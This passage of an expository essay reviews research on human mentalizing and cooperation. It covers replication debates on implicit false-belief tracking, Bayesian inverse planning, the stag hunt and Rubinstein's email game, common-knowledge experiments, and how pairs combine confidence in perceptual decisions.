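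*Measuring Mentalizing Ability* reports an experiment with a speeded-up version of the films and disputes that timing can explain the whole effect. But the lamp experiments are hard to rebut because they separate the two explanations directly. They do not apply to the infant result, because the infants pressed no keys and that result depends instead on what a longer look means.

### Where people look before someone acts

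A toddler who knows what someone believes may look ahead to where that person will go. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked ahead in this way. The children watched an actor who was about to reach through one of two windows for an object but was wrong about where it was. They tended to look first at the window she would reach through if she acted on her false belief.

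Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed with 48 children and again with 78. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, followed the original films and procedure as closely as possible, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the 160 toddlers looked towards where the actor was about to reach, even when predicting her action did not require considering a false belief.

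The failure is hard to interpret because if toddlers do not look ahead at all, their gaze cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. Results have also failed to replicate in adults. In *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019) ask whether automatic tracking does not exist or these methods are too poor to detect it.

ManyBabies 2, an international collaboration that includes researchers on both sides of the dispute, set out to build a better test. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report its first results in the preprint *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. They made new films in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of the two exits. The bear follows, and while he is inside the tunnel, viewers' eye movements show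 where they expect him to come out. In the four practice films, both toddlers and adults looked at the correct exit more often than expected by chance.

The test films compared a bear who knew where the mouse was with one who did not, which is a simpler contrast than one between true and false beliefs. The mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either watched the move or missed all the hiding because he was standing outside a door with his back turned. The team tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months in 47 laboratories. Zimmer (2025) includes the full manuscript in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, and its estimates imply the following shares of looking time for the exit near the mouse, out of the time people spent looking at either exit:

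| | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults took account of what the bear had seen without being told to. This is good evidence that people sometimes do so spontaneously, but a spontaneous process isn't necessarily automatic. The adults had nothing to do except watch a chase, and thinking about what the bear knows is a natural way to follow it. Samson's viewers, by contrast, had a task that gave them no reason to consider the figure.

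Adults mistakenly looked mostly at the exit by the empty box, although a bear who doesn't know where the mouse is could go either way. They seem to have assumed that an ignorant bear would choose wrongly. Young children may pass the two-box version of the Maxi test by making the same assumption, as Fabricius's three-box version suggested. The result therefore shows that adults distinguish knowing from not knowing, but not that they attribute any particular belief to the bear.

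The toddlers did the reverse of what the team had predicted. They looked at the mouse's exit in both conditions, but more when the bear did not know where the mouse was. One possible reason is that they had too much to follow. Adults looked back and forth between the two animals while the mouse changed boxes, especially when the bear was watching, but toddlers mostly watched the mouse. A much more generous interpretation, also discussed in the manuscript in Zimmer, is that toddlers understood that the bear was lost and expected the mouse to signal to him. The team thought of these explanations after seeing the data, and nobody has tested them yet.

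McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that testing more children will not settle this question. They draw on a decade of ManyBabies projects, several of which produced null results or the opposite of what researchers had predicted. A large sample can confirm that infants look longer at one thing than another, but not whether they are surprised, interested or confused. The same doubt applies to the infants in Kovács's Smurf study.

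### What is left for the we-mode

The experiments Frith relied on no longer show that people represent each other's goals, knowledge and beliefs automatically, and later work has not settled the question. *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information* concludes that people easily and without prompting track what a partner might know. By contrast, in *No signs of automatic perspective-taking or its modulation by joint attention*, three-year-olds searched for an object that had moved, and where they searched did not depend on whether another person had been attending with them when the object was in its old place.

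Frith also allowed for a weaker form of the we-mode, in which partners only change which objects stand out for each other. This form is easier to defend. If Ben turns towards a jar and Anna's attention follows, the jar stands out for her too, and their cooking goes the same way whether she responded to his mental state or to the angle of his head.

This works only while Ben's behaviour shows what he knows. If Anna moves the jar while he is out of the room, she cannot tell from his posture when he returns that he expects it in the old place. She has to remember what he saw. The films of the bear suggest that adults may do this unprompted, but not that they would do it while busy with something else. A team that relies on its members to notice each other's false beliefs automatically therefore depends on an ability that psychologists have not managed to demonstrate.

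### Working backwards from an action

When Anna sees Ben walk to a cupboard, she can consider what he would have to want and believe for that to be sensible. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this idea into a mathematical model called inverse planning. People plan by using their beliefs and desires to choose an action. An observer who assumes that someone plans sensibly can work backward from the action to the beliefs and desires that probably led to it.

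The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(belief | action) = P(action | belief) × P(belief) / P(action)

P(belief) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the belief before seeing the action. P(action | belief) is the probability that someone with that belief would act this way. P(action) is the probability of the action averaged over all possible beliefs.

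Suppose Anna has moved the salt from the cupboard to a drawer. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Ben saw her and knows where it is, and a 30 per cent chance that he still believes it is in the cupboard. Ben needs salt and opens the cupboard. Anna assumes that nine times out of ten he would look first where he believes the salt is.

| Ben believes the salt is in the | Prior | Chance that he opens the cupboard | Prior × chance | Revised probability |
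|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Drawer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.34, which is P(action). Dividing each product by 0.34 gives the last column. Observing this one action raises the probability that Ben is mistaken from 30 to 79 per cent.

Anna's figure of nine times out of ten stands in for a theory of how people plan. These models usually make the probability of an action proportional to exp(βU), where U is how well the action serves the person's desires if their belief is true, and β is how reliably they choose the better option. If going to the wrong place first lowers U by one unit and β is 2.2, then 90 per cent of the time Ben first goes to the place he believes is right. If β is 0, he chooses at random, so Anna can't learn anything about his beliefs by watching him.

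She also has to consider what else Ben might want, because the same action can support different conclusions about his beliefs depending on his possible goals. Suppose the glasses are in the cupboard, Ben knows this, and he is as likely to want a glass as the salt. If he believes that the salt is in the cupboard, he will still open the cupboard 90 per cent of the time. If he knows that the salt is in the drawer, he will open the cupboard half the time, because he may want a glass. The products become 0.27 and 0.35, and the probability that he is mistaken is only 44 per cent.

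### How well the models fit

In 2009, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed that a model of this kind closely matched people's judgements about which goal a moving figure was heading for. Two years later they tested a version that inferred desires and beliefs together. People watched films of a student looking for lunch on a campus where food trucks park in two places, one out of sight behind a building. In one film, he walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. The natural conclusion is that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which is not on campus that day. To reach that conclusion, a viewer has to consider both what he wanted and what he thought he might find.

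The model's estimates of what the student wanted had a correlation of about 0.9 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for what he had believed was lower, about 0.76. A simpler model, in which the student always knows where the trucks are, matched people's ratings of his beliefs far less closely, so their judgements evidently depended on what he could see.

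The researchers compared the model with average ratings, so the match is weaker evidence about any one viewer. It also shows only that people reach answers similar to the model's, not that they do the same calculation. The student in the films had a few possible beliefs and desires, which the researchers listed in advance. In ordinary life, Anna would have to think of the possibilities herself, and the calculation grows very quickly as she adds more.

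Assuming that people act sensibly causes a different kind of error. Ben may know that the salt is in the drawer but open the cupboard out of habit. An observer who expects him to plan would wrongly conclude that he thinks the salt is in the cupboard. To avoid this, she needs a model of both how people plan and how they fail to, but the simple version of inverse planning allows only for random slips.

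### The pull of one's own viewpoint

People find it hard to keep their own knowledge separate from another person's. In Samson's experiment, people took longer to say how many discs a figure in a room could see when they themselves could see a different number. Edwards and Low (2019) describe converging evidence that adults struggle to overcome such egocentric biases when they judge others' beliefs, and add that mental load makes reasoning about beliefs worse.

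Boaz Keysar and colleagues found the bias in a game where two people sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves and one tells the other which objects to move. In one version, participants hid a roll of tape in a bag, so they knew their partner could not see it. The partner then asked them to move "the tape", meaning a cassette they could both see. Most participants tried to move the bag at least once.

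Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found a subtler form of this mistake with a story like Maxi's, in which someone moves a girl's violin to another of four containers while she is away. Adults who knew which container it was in thought the girl was more likely to look there than did adults who knew only that it had moved, but only if that container was in a plausible place. But when Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the study several times, they estimated that the effect was less than half as large as first reported. Adults seem to make this mistake, but it is probably small in a simple story.

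*Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016) offers one possible explanation for why cognitive load makes it harder to track what others believe. People consider several beliefs the other person might have, and by default they select the one they hold themselves. To attribute a different belief, they have to inhibit that default, which takes effort.

Starting from one's own belief is often reasonable. Most people know where most things in their own kitchen are, so an observer who assumes that they share her beliefs about this will usually be right. In Bayesian terms, she has a strong prior that they know. If Anna had been 95 per cent sure that Ben knew about the drawer, seeing him open the cupboard would have raised the probability that he was mistaken only from 5 to 32 per cent, and she would still have thought he probably knew.

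A strong prior cannot explain the mistake with the tape, though. The participants had hidden the tape themselves and had no reason to think their partner knew about it. They had the right information about his knowledge and failed to use it in time. Better evidence about what a partner has seen can help correct a mistaken prior, but people who already have that evidence need time and attention to apply it.

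Either mistake can also affect what partners tell each other. If Anna assumes that Ben knows about the street lamp, she has no reason to mention it, and he may take her word that the car was green.

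## How beliefs about a partner's beliefs decide whether to cooperate

Before Anna and Ben can act together, each has to decide whether to take part. Frith calls this decision the key first step in joint action and argues that people must reflect on each other's minds to make it. He illustrates it with the stag hunt, a coordination game in which players gain by matching their choices.

### The stag hunt

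Anna and Ben each choose, without talking, whether to hunt a stag or a rabbit. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The table gives Anna's payoffs, and Ben's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Ben hunts the stag | Ben hunts a rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Anna hunts the stag | 5 | 0 |
| Anna hunts a rabbit | 3 | 3 |

If p is the probability that Ben hunts the stag, Anna expects 5p from the stag and 3 from a rabbit. The stag is the better choice only if 5p is more than 3, which means p is above 0.6. If she thinks he is equally likely to choose either, she expects 2.5 from the stag and should hunt a rabbit, although both would be better off hunting the stag together.

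The game has two stable outcomes: both players hunt the stag, or both hunt rabbits. In either case, neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. Hunting the stag together pays both players more, but as *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* explains, the higher payoff does not in itself give a player a reason to hunt the stag. Anna gets her 5 only if Ben hunts the stag too, and Ben gets his only if Anna does.

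Ben will join only if he thinks the probability that Anna will join is above 0.6. To predict what he will do, Anna has to estimate how confident he is that she will join. His confidence depends on how confident he thinks she is that he will join, and so on without end.

Following this regress further doesn't help her, because the outcome depends on the belief she starts with. If she assumes at first that Ben chooses at random, she will hunt a rabbit. If he reasons the same way about her, he will hunt a rabbit too, and every further step gives the same answer. If she had started by giving him a 70 per cent chance of hunting the stag, hunting the stag would have been worth 3.5 to her, and every further step would have favoured it. The players therefore need a reason for confidence from outside the regress.

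### The lunch e-mail

Frith imagines emailing Cecilia to suggest lunch. He should go only if he is confident that she will be there, but he can't be sure that she received his message. If she confirms, she can't be sure that he received her confirmation. He could acknowledge it, but then he couldn't be sure that she received his acknowledgement.

They never reach common knowledge, however many messages they exchange. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit. If the chain stops at some point, they have only shared knowledge. If each knows the fact but doesn't know whether the other does, their knowledge is private.

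In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this problem into the electronic mail game, adapted here to use the hunters' payoffs. A stag is in the forest on half of all days, and only Anna can see whether it is there. Anyone who hunts a stag on a day without one gets 0. On days with a stag, Anna's computer automatically e-mails Ben's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each hunter can see how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

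If Ben has received nothing, the chance that there is no stag is 99 per cent, so he hunts a rabbit. Now suppose Anna has seen a stag but has received no confirmation. Either her message or Ben's reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because his reply could get lost only if her message had arrived. So there is a little more than a 50 per cent chance that Ben received nothing and is hunting a rabbit. Anna needs a 60 per cent chance that he is hunting the stag to hunt it herself, and the chance is below 50 per cent, so she hunts a rabbit too.

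Next, suppose Ben received her first message and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. By the same reasoning, his confirmation probably got lost, in which case Anna would hunt a rabbit. So he hunts a rabbit too. The same argument applies to every later message. On nine out of ten days with a stag, at least ten messages get through, but two rational hunters still hunt rabbits.

This result depends on how risky it is to hunt the stag. If a rabbit were worth only 2, Anna would need a probability of just 0.4, and the argument would fail at its second step.

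It also depends on the computers always replying, because a missing reply then means that a message was lost. If the exchange instead ends by design after one confirmation, Ben doesn't expect an answer, so not getting one gives him no reason for doubt. His confirmation has a 99 per cent chance of having arrived, which makes the stag worth 4.95 to him. If Anna has received it, she knows that he will come. Cecilia is in Ben's position, and Frith notes that her single confirmation is usually enough in practice. People collaborate when they are confident enough in their partner, even though they can never be certain.

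*Beyond unison*, an article on joint music-making, describes a formal counterpart of this called common p-belief. It means that everyone believes something with a probability of at least p, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone else does, and so on. When p is close to 1, people can behave much as they would with common knowledge. After Anna receives the single confirmation, the hunters have common p-belief that the hunt is on, with p equal to 0.99. In Rubinstein's version, each hunter thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last message got lost, however many arrived before it.

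People who witness something together may not need to exchange messages about it. If Anna and Ben stand side by side when a stag walks past, each sees the stag and sees the other seeing it. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people store this shared knowledge compactly, as a sense that the fact is "out there" for everyone, and can work out particular beliefs about beliefs when they need them.

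### Experiments on common knowledge

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues tested whether people act differently on shared knowledge than on common knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) reports that the researchers paid players based on the outcome.

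The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes a version of the task in which participants play a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, which is worth the risk only if a butcher makes the hot dogs. About 10 per cent made buns when a messenger told them that day's hot dog price and they had no information about what the butcher knew. Just under half did when they also learned that the butcher knew the price, or that he knew that they knew it. When a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone, about 90 per cent did.

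The loudspeaker increased cooperation much more than it would have if each extra layer of knowledge made people only a little more willing to cooperate. Thomas and colleagues infer that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category. But nearly half of the participants with only shared knowledge also took the risk, so people evidently don't need common knowledge to cooperate.

De Freitas and colleagues point out that this evidence doesn't show whether people think about what others know. A public announcement might prompt people to coordinate directly, much as corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon. The researchers therefore asked people what the characters in a story knew about each other.

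In their first study, De Freitas and colleagues asked 60 people about two neighbours, Edward and Sally. In one version of the story, the two saw a car crash while talking to each other. In another, Edward saw it alone, and Sally learned from her roommate about the crash and that he had witnessed it. Participants rated how sure they were that Edward held various beliefs. When the neighbours had seen the crash together, the average rating was 88 out of 100 for his belief that it had happened, and fell only to 73 for a belief with six layers of who knew what about whom. The researchers also presented a belief with 18 layers, far too many for anyone to follow, and asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with. One commentator thought that such a belief was justified however many layers it had. When the neighbours had seen the crash together, 63 per cent of participants agreed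 with this commentator, compared with 23 per cent when Sally had heard about it from her roommate.

The second study used animated films of two security guards who see someone spill coffee. Of the 57 participants, 89.5 per cent accepted the 18-layer belief when the guards could see each other, compared with 17.5 per cent when each guard watched from a hiding place. But even for the hidden guards, participants rated beliefs about each other's knowledge at 30 to 35, when an ideal observer would have given the lowest possible rating. They seem to have assumed that each guard knew what the other knew, much as people assume that others share their own knowledge. A hunter who makes this mistake might go after a stag that her partner doesn't know about.

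These studies show that people can draw the right conclusions from a public event when asked, but the participants did not have to coordinate with anyone. The loudspeaker may therefore have influenced the bakers without their reasoning this way.

### Working out how deeply a partner thinks

When there is no announcement, a partner's moves may give a clue. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) models a stag hunt in which the players take turns moving around a board and can see where the other is going. It sorts players by depth of recursion, the number of layers in their reasoning about each other. A first-order player ignores the other's goals. A second-order player assumes that the other is first-order, a third-order player assumes that the other is second-order, and so on. The best depth is one more than the partner's. Real players can't add layers forever, so each has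 an upper limit on the depth they will consider in a partner.

First-order players in the model expect no deliberate help, so they value the stag only when the other hunter happens to be well placed, and they end up hunting rabbits. Higher-order players hunt the stag together. In Anna's single-round game, by contrast, extra depth of reasoning only repeated her starting assumption. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, which adds attitudes to risk to a similar model, also finds that the stag becomes more attractive with depth. It argues that this could not happen in the classical set-up without an additional mechanism, so depth alone doesn't guarantee cooperation.

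A player estimates a partner's depth by comparing how probable the partner's moves would be at each depth. Observers use the same Bayesian method to infer a single belief from behaviour. Suppose Anna thinks that Ben is equally likely to be a deep thinker, who will help with the stag, or a shallow one, who will not. His first step leads towards both the stag and a rabbit. A deep thinker would take it 60 per cent of the time and a shallow one 50 per cent, so the probability that he is a deep thinker rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55 per cent. His next step leads away from the rabbit. If a deep thinker would take it 60 per cent of the time and a shallow one only 20 per cent, the probability rises to about 78 per cent.

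After the first step, Anna's best guess is that Ben will help. But at 55 per cent the stag is worth only 2.7 to her, so she should still prefer a rabbit. After the second step the stag is worth 3.9, so she should hunt it. Her best guess is the same, but her confidence in it has risen. Frith says that a player in this model has to estimate both the partner's depth and how certain that estimate is. He regards this certainty as metacognitive knowledge, like certainty about something one has seen.

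The players in the 2008 model use certainty less than Frith's description suggests. They calculate a probability for each possible depth, but then act as if the most likely one were correct. Such a player would have gone for the stag at 55 per cent. Frith also cites a brain-imaging study of the game, in which uncertainty about the partner's strategy was accompanied by more activity in Brodmann area 10, at the very front of the brain. Other studies link the same region to people's judgements about their own perception. But it is also active when people switch between tasks or remember to do something later, so the overlap is weak evidence that a single process assesses both kinds of certainty.

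Yoshida and colleagues tested their model on six people, who each played 40 rounds with a computer partner. A rabbit was worth 10 points to the hunter who caught it, and the stag was worth 20 to each hunter. Players lost a point for every move. One program usually went for a rabbit, while another chased the stag even when a rabbit was close. Models in which players adjusted their depth of reasoning to their partner explained people's moves better than models with a fixed depth, and the best of them capped that depth at five.

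That figure is surprisingly high, because studies of games played only once usually find a depth of about one to three. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that repeated play may encourage deeper thinking. But they pooled data from only six people, and the deeper levels were hard to tell apart because those levels lead to almost the same moves. The evidence that people adapted to their partner is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular depth. Yoshida and colleagues also do not claim that players made these calculations consciously.

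Cooperation alone doesn't show that players are modelling their partners. Yoshida and colleagues prove that players who ignore each other's goals can reach the same stable pattern of behaviour as players who model them, if they value each other's rewards as well as their own. The researchers suggest that birds feed their young in this way, without a theory of mind. The difference is visible only before behaviour settles, when a player who models her partner changes strategy as she learns about him, while one who only values his rewards keeps to the same strategy.

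### When deeper modelling pays

Being able to predict a partner also helps in cheating him. Frith notes that research on mentalizing often emphasises deception, because anyone who can deceive must be able to mentalize. Yoshida and colleagues' model cannot represent deception, since its players treat each other's strategies as fixed. To mislead Ben, Anna has to consider how her actions will change his mind.

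Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players who differ in how far they model each other's beliefs. A level-0 player estimates how often the other player makes each choice and expects those frequencies to continue. A level-1 player assumes that she faces a level-0 player and works out what he is learning from her choices. Players at level 2 and above must also infer which lower level the other player is on. The researchers paired every level from 0 to 4 with every other in two games, for up to 512 rounds.

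One game was hide and seek, in which the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. Players who reasoned at a higher level beat those who reasoned at a lower one. If Anna has often hidden in the barn, a level-0 seeker looks there, and a level-1 Anna expects this and hides somewhere else. The level-0 player's predictions about a level-1 opponent were almost always wrong. But the higher-level player's winnings shrank as the gap in levels grew, because a higher-level player has more possibilities to consider and so predicts less accurately.

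The other game, battle of the sexes, rewards two players for making the same choice, though each prefers a different one. For example, Anna and Ben want to spend the evening together, but she prefers a concert and he prefers a film. Two level-0 players did badly, and so did two level-1 players. Players did much better when their levels differed, and level-1 players with a deeper partner did best. Depth beyond level 2 brought no further gain.

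Two level-2 players also coordinated well, partly because each wrongly assumed that the other must be on a lower level. After enough rounds, one came to treat her partner as level 0 and the other treated his as level 1, so they behaved like a pair with different levels.

Devaine and colleagues then simulated evolution by letting successful types become more common. The type that reasoned most deeply took over when all encounters were competitive, but the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2 when all were cooperative. This could explain why people's reasoning about each other seems shallow, without assuming that deeper thought is too demanding for the brain.

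The result does not show that cooperation in general requires little mentalizing, because battle of the sexes only tests whether players can match each other's choices. Neither player has a safe option like the rabbit in the stag hunt, so the game does not test whether they dare to rely on each other. The researchers also tried the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Players at every level of mentalizing betrayed their partner, since understanding a partner more deeply does not give a selfish player any reason to treat him well.

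### Volunteering in a group

Modelling each person separately quickly becomes impractical as a group grows, and it is impossible if nobody knows who did what. Khalvati, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling other minds*, studied such a case with the volunteer's dilemma, in which a few people must bear a cost to benefit everyone. In each round, five players received one unit of money and could keep it or contribute it. If enough of them contributed (two in some games, four in others), all five received two units. Players saw only the total number of contributions. The 29 participants thought they were playing with other people, but a computer program based on human choices played the other four players.

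In a single round, a contribution affects the reward only if exactly one more contributor is needed. It costs one unit and secures two, so it pays only if the chance that it is needed is above 50 per cent. Suppose each of the other four players contributes with probability θ. With a threshold of two, exactly one of them must contribute. The probability of this is 4θ(1 − θ)³, which is at most about 42 per cent. With a threshold of four, exactly three must contribute, and the maximum is the same. A selfish player who considered only the current round would therefore never contribute. Yet participants contributed 33 per cent of the time when the threshold was two and 55 per cent when it was four.

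Khalvati and colleagues explain this by assuming that people also think about later rounds. In their model, a player estimates θ for the average group member and believes that her own contribution will encourage others to contribute. She bases her estimate on a tally of past contributions and refusals. The tally starts with imaginary contributions and refusals that represent her initial expectations. If she starts with 60 contributions and 40 refusals, she expects people to contribute 60 per cent of the time. After a round in which all five contribute, the tally is 65 to 40 and her estimate rises to 62 per cent. The full model also gives older rounds slightly less weight. The player then chooses the action that she expects to bring her the most over many rounds.

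Khalvati and colleagues fitted their model to 11 of each person's 12 games and used it to predict choices in the remaining one. It correctly predicted about 77 per cent of choices, compared with about 73 per cent for a model in which people repeat choices that were rewarded before, a small but statistically significant advantage. A third model, based only on the previous round, was correct for 47 per cent. When the researchers stopped their own model from updating its estimate of the group, its accuracy in fitting people's choices fell from 84 to 66 per cent.

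A player who wants to influence later rounds has little reason to contribute near the end of a game, but people kept contributing. The model matched their choices better when it assumed about 50 rounds instead of the actual 15. People may well treat any group as one they will meet again, as Khalvati and colleagues suggest. They may also care about what the others receive. *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups* includes this possibility in one of its models of the same dilemma.

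Khalvati and colleagues' players, whom they describe as modelling the "mind of the group", estimate how often people contribute, which is close to what Devaine's level-0 players do. The main addition is the assumption that others will respond to one's own example. With that assumption, people can decide whether to volunteer without working out what any particular person believes.

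## How two people combine their confidence into one decision

Two people who have agreed to act together may still disagree about what they saw, as Anna and Ben do about the colour of the car. Most earlier research found that groups rarely outperform their best member, which suggested that such pairs had little reason to talk it over. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) found that pairs can do better than their better member if they share their confidence. They also calculated how unequal two partners can be before the pair should leave the decision to one of them. Frith took part in this research, and his own argument relies on its experiments with faint signals.

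### A task with little to share except confidence

Two people sat in the same room, each with a screen. On every trial, a ring of six striped patches appeared twice, for 85 milliseconds each time. In one of the two displays, one patch had slightly more contrast than the others. Each person privately chose which display they thought it was. If their choices differed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. In most of the experiments, the computer then told them the correct answer.

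This is a much simpler version of Anna and Ben's problem. The partners have no evidence to look up and few reasons to give each other, so they can usefully share little more than which display they chose and how sure they are.

Bahrami and colleagues measured performance by plotting how often a person answered "second" against the contrast difference, which is positive when the target is in the second display and negative when it is in the first. This psychometric curve rises from near 0 to near 100 per cent. If a person can see small differences clearly, their answers switch from "first" to "second" over a narrow range, so the curve is steep. Its steepest slope, s, measures sensitivity to the target, not metacognitive sensitivity. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a person's impressions, then s = 1/√(2πσ²), so halving the noise doubles the slope.

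### Four models of a pair

The pair's joint answers produce a curve with its own slope. Bahrami and colleagues calculated how steep it could be under four assumptions about what partners tell each other.

In the coin-flip model, two people share only their choices and pick one at random when they disagree. In the second model, they also share only their choices, but they learn from feedback who is more accurate and follow that person. In weighted confidence sharing, each tells the other how confident they are on that trial. In direct signal sharing, they tell each other what they perceived and how noisy their perception is, which lets them combine their perceptions much as Anna's brain can combine what she sees with what she hears.

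The table's last two columns give the pair's sensitivity when the better partner's s is 1 and the other's is 0.8 or 0.3.

| Model | Pair's sensitivity | 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Following the better partner | max(s₁, s₂) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted confidence sharing | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Direct signal sharing | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

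The collective benefit is the pair's performance divided by that of its better member. The better partner's s is 1, so these figures are also the collective benefit. Partners who share confidence gain 27 per cent in the first case and lose 8 per cent in the second.

### Where the formula for sharing confidence comes from

Let D be the true contrast difference. Anna's impression of it, x₁, is D plus a random error with standard deviation σ₁. She answers "second" if x₁ is above zero and "first" if it is below. A strong impression is weaker evidence if her impressions are noisy, so the model defines her confidence as the size of the ratio x₁/σ₁. The sign of the ratio gives her answer. Ben's ratio is x₂/σ₂.

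The pair adds the two ratios and answers "second" if the total is above zero. If Anna's ratio is 0.5 and Ben's is −1.2, the total is −0.7 and they answer "first". So when they disagree, the more confident partner decides.

On average, Anna's ratio is D/σ₁ and Ben's is D/σ₂, so the total averages D(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂). Dividing each impression by its own noise leaves each ratio with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 2, and the total has a standard deviation of √2. The ratio of signal to noise is then

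D(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2

For Anna alone, it would be D/σ₁. The pair therefore performs like a single observer whose 1/σ is (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2. Since s is proportional to 1/σ, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Two equally good partners are together 2/√2, or about 1.41, times as sensitive as either alone, because their signals add up while their errors partly cancel.

Under direct signal sharing, the partners divide each impression by σ² instead of σ, which gives a noisy observer less weight. The calculation is otherwise the same, and the pair's sensitivity becomes √(s₁² + s₂²), which is always higher than the better partner's own.

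Sharing confidence helps a pair only if the less sensitive partner is more than about two-fifths as sensitive as the better one. If the better partner's sensitivity is 1 and the other's is r, the pair's sensitivity is (1 + r)/√2, which is more than 1 only when r is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that, the pair does worse than the better partner would alone.

### How a weak partner does harm

Suppose Anna's noise is 1 and Ben's is 3.3, so Ben's sensitivity is about 0.3 times Anna's. The target is in the second display and D is 1. Anna's impression is 0.8, so she answers "second" with a ratio of 0.8. Ben's is −3, so he answers "first" with a ratio of −0.9. Because Ben is slightly more confident, the pair chooses his answer, which is wrong. If they had shared their signals directly, his impression would have counted for −3/3.3², or about −0.27, and Anna's 0.8 would have outweighed it.

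Bahrami and colleagues explain that the ratio combines the strength of an impression with its reliability. When Ben reports his confidence, Anna cannot tell whether his impression was weak but clear or strong but noisy, so she cannot discount his report correctly.

Following the more confident person can do harm because, for an observer like Ben, the ratio is a poor estimate of the probability of being right. If every target had a strength of 1, Bayes' rule would give impressions like Anna's an 83 per cent chance of being right and impressions like Ben's 63 per cent, even though his ratio is larger. A well-calibrated Ben would know that such a strong impression of a faint target must be mostly noise. If he had said "63 per cent", the pair would have followed Anna. The loss in the model therefore comes from a weak partner who does not allow for how hard the task is for him.

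### What the pairs did

In the first experiment, 15 pairs saw identical displays, and the less sensitive partner always had more than half the other's sensitivity. The pairs did significantly better than their better members. This result ruled out the coin-flip model and the model in which pairs follow the better partner, since neither allows a pair to exceed its better member. The result did not distinguish between the other two models, which make almost the same prediction for partners with similar sensitivity.

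In the second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues varied how equal the partners were by secretly adding visual noise to the displays of one partner, both or neither, in random order, for 11 pairs. Pairs outperformed their better partner when both had the same amount of noise. When only one had it, pairs did no better on average than the better partner and significantly worse than direct signal sharing predicts. When one partner had less than 0.4 of the other's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than its better member.

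Weighted confidence sharing predicts that collective benefit will equal 0.71 + 0.71r, where r is the ratio of the partners' sensitivities. The best-fitting line was 0.74 + 0.60r, which crosses the break-even point at r = 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41. The evidence for this line is probably weaker than it looks. Each pair supplied four of the 44 points, so the points are not independent. Collective benefit and r also both have the better partner's sensitivity as their denominator, so an error in measuring it would push them in the same direction and make them look more closely related.

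The third experiment tested whether partners needed to talk. Partners in the 14 pairs saw each other's choices and received feedback but could not communicate anything else. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them to decide for both. The pairs did no better than their better partner. Over many trials with feedback, they could have learned who was usually right, but to beat the better partner they would have needed to know who was more likely to be right on a given trial.

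In the fourth experiment, 11 pairs could talk but never found out whether they were right. They still did better than their better member, and their results did not differ significantly from the model's prediction. Confidence can therefore help people choose between their judgements when nobody can tell them the answer, as is the case for Anna and Ben with the police.

Each experiment had only 11 to 15 pairs, so the lack of a significant difference between the results and the model is only modest support for it. The pairs might also have shared their impressions and their reliability separately and then used this information badly. Bahrami and colleagues think this unlikely because they never heard a pair share the two separately, but accept that their data cannot exclude it.

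### A shared vocabulary for confidence

The model assumes both partners report confidence on the same scale. If Anna says "fairly sure" when her ratio is 1 and Ben says it when his is 2, the pair will sometimes follow the wrong person even though both are honest.

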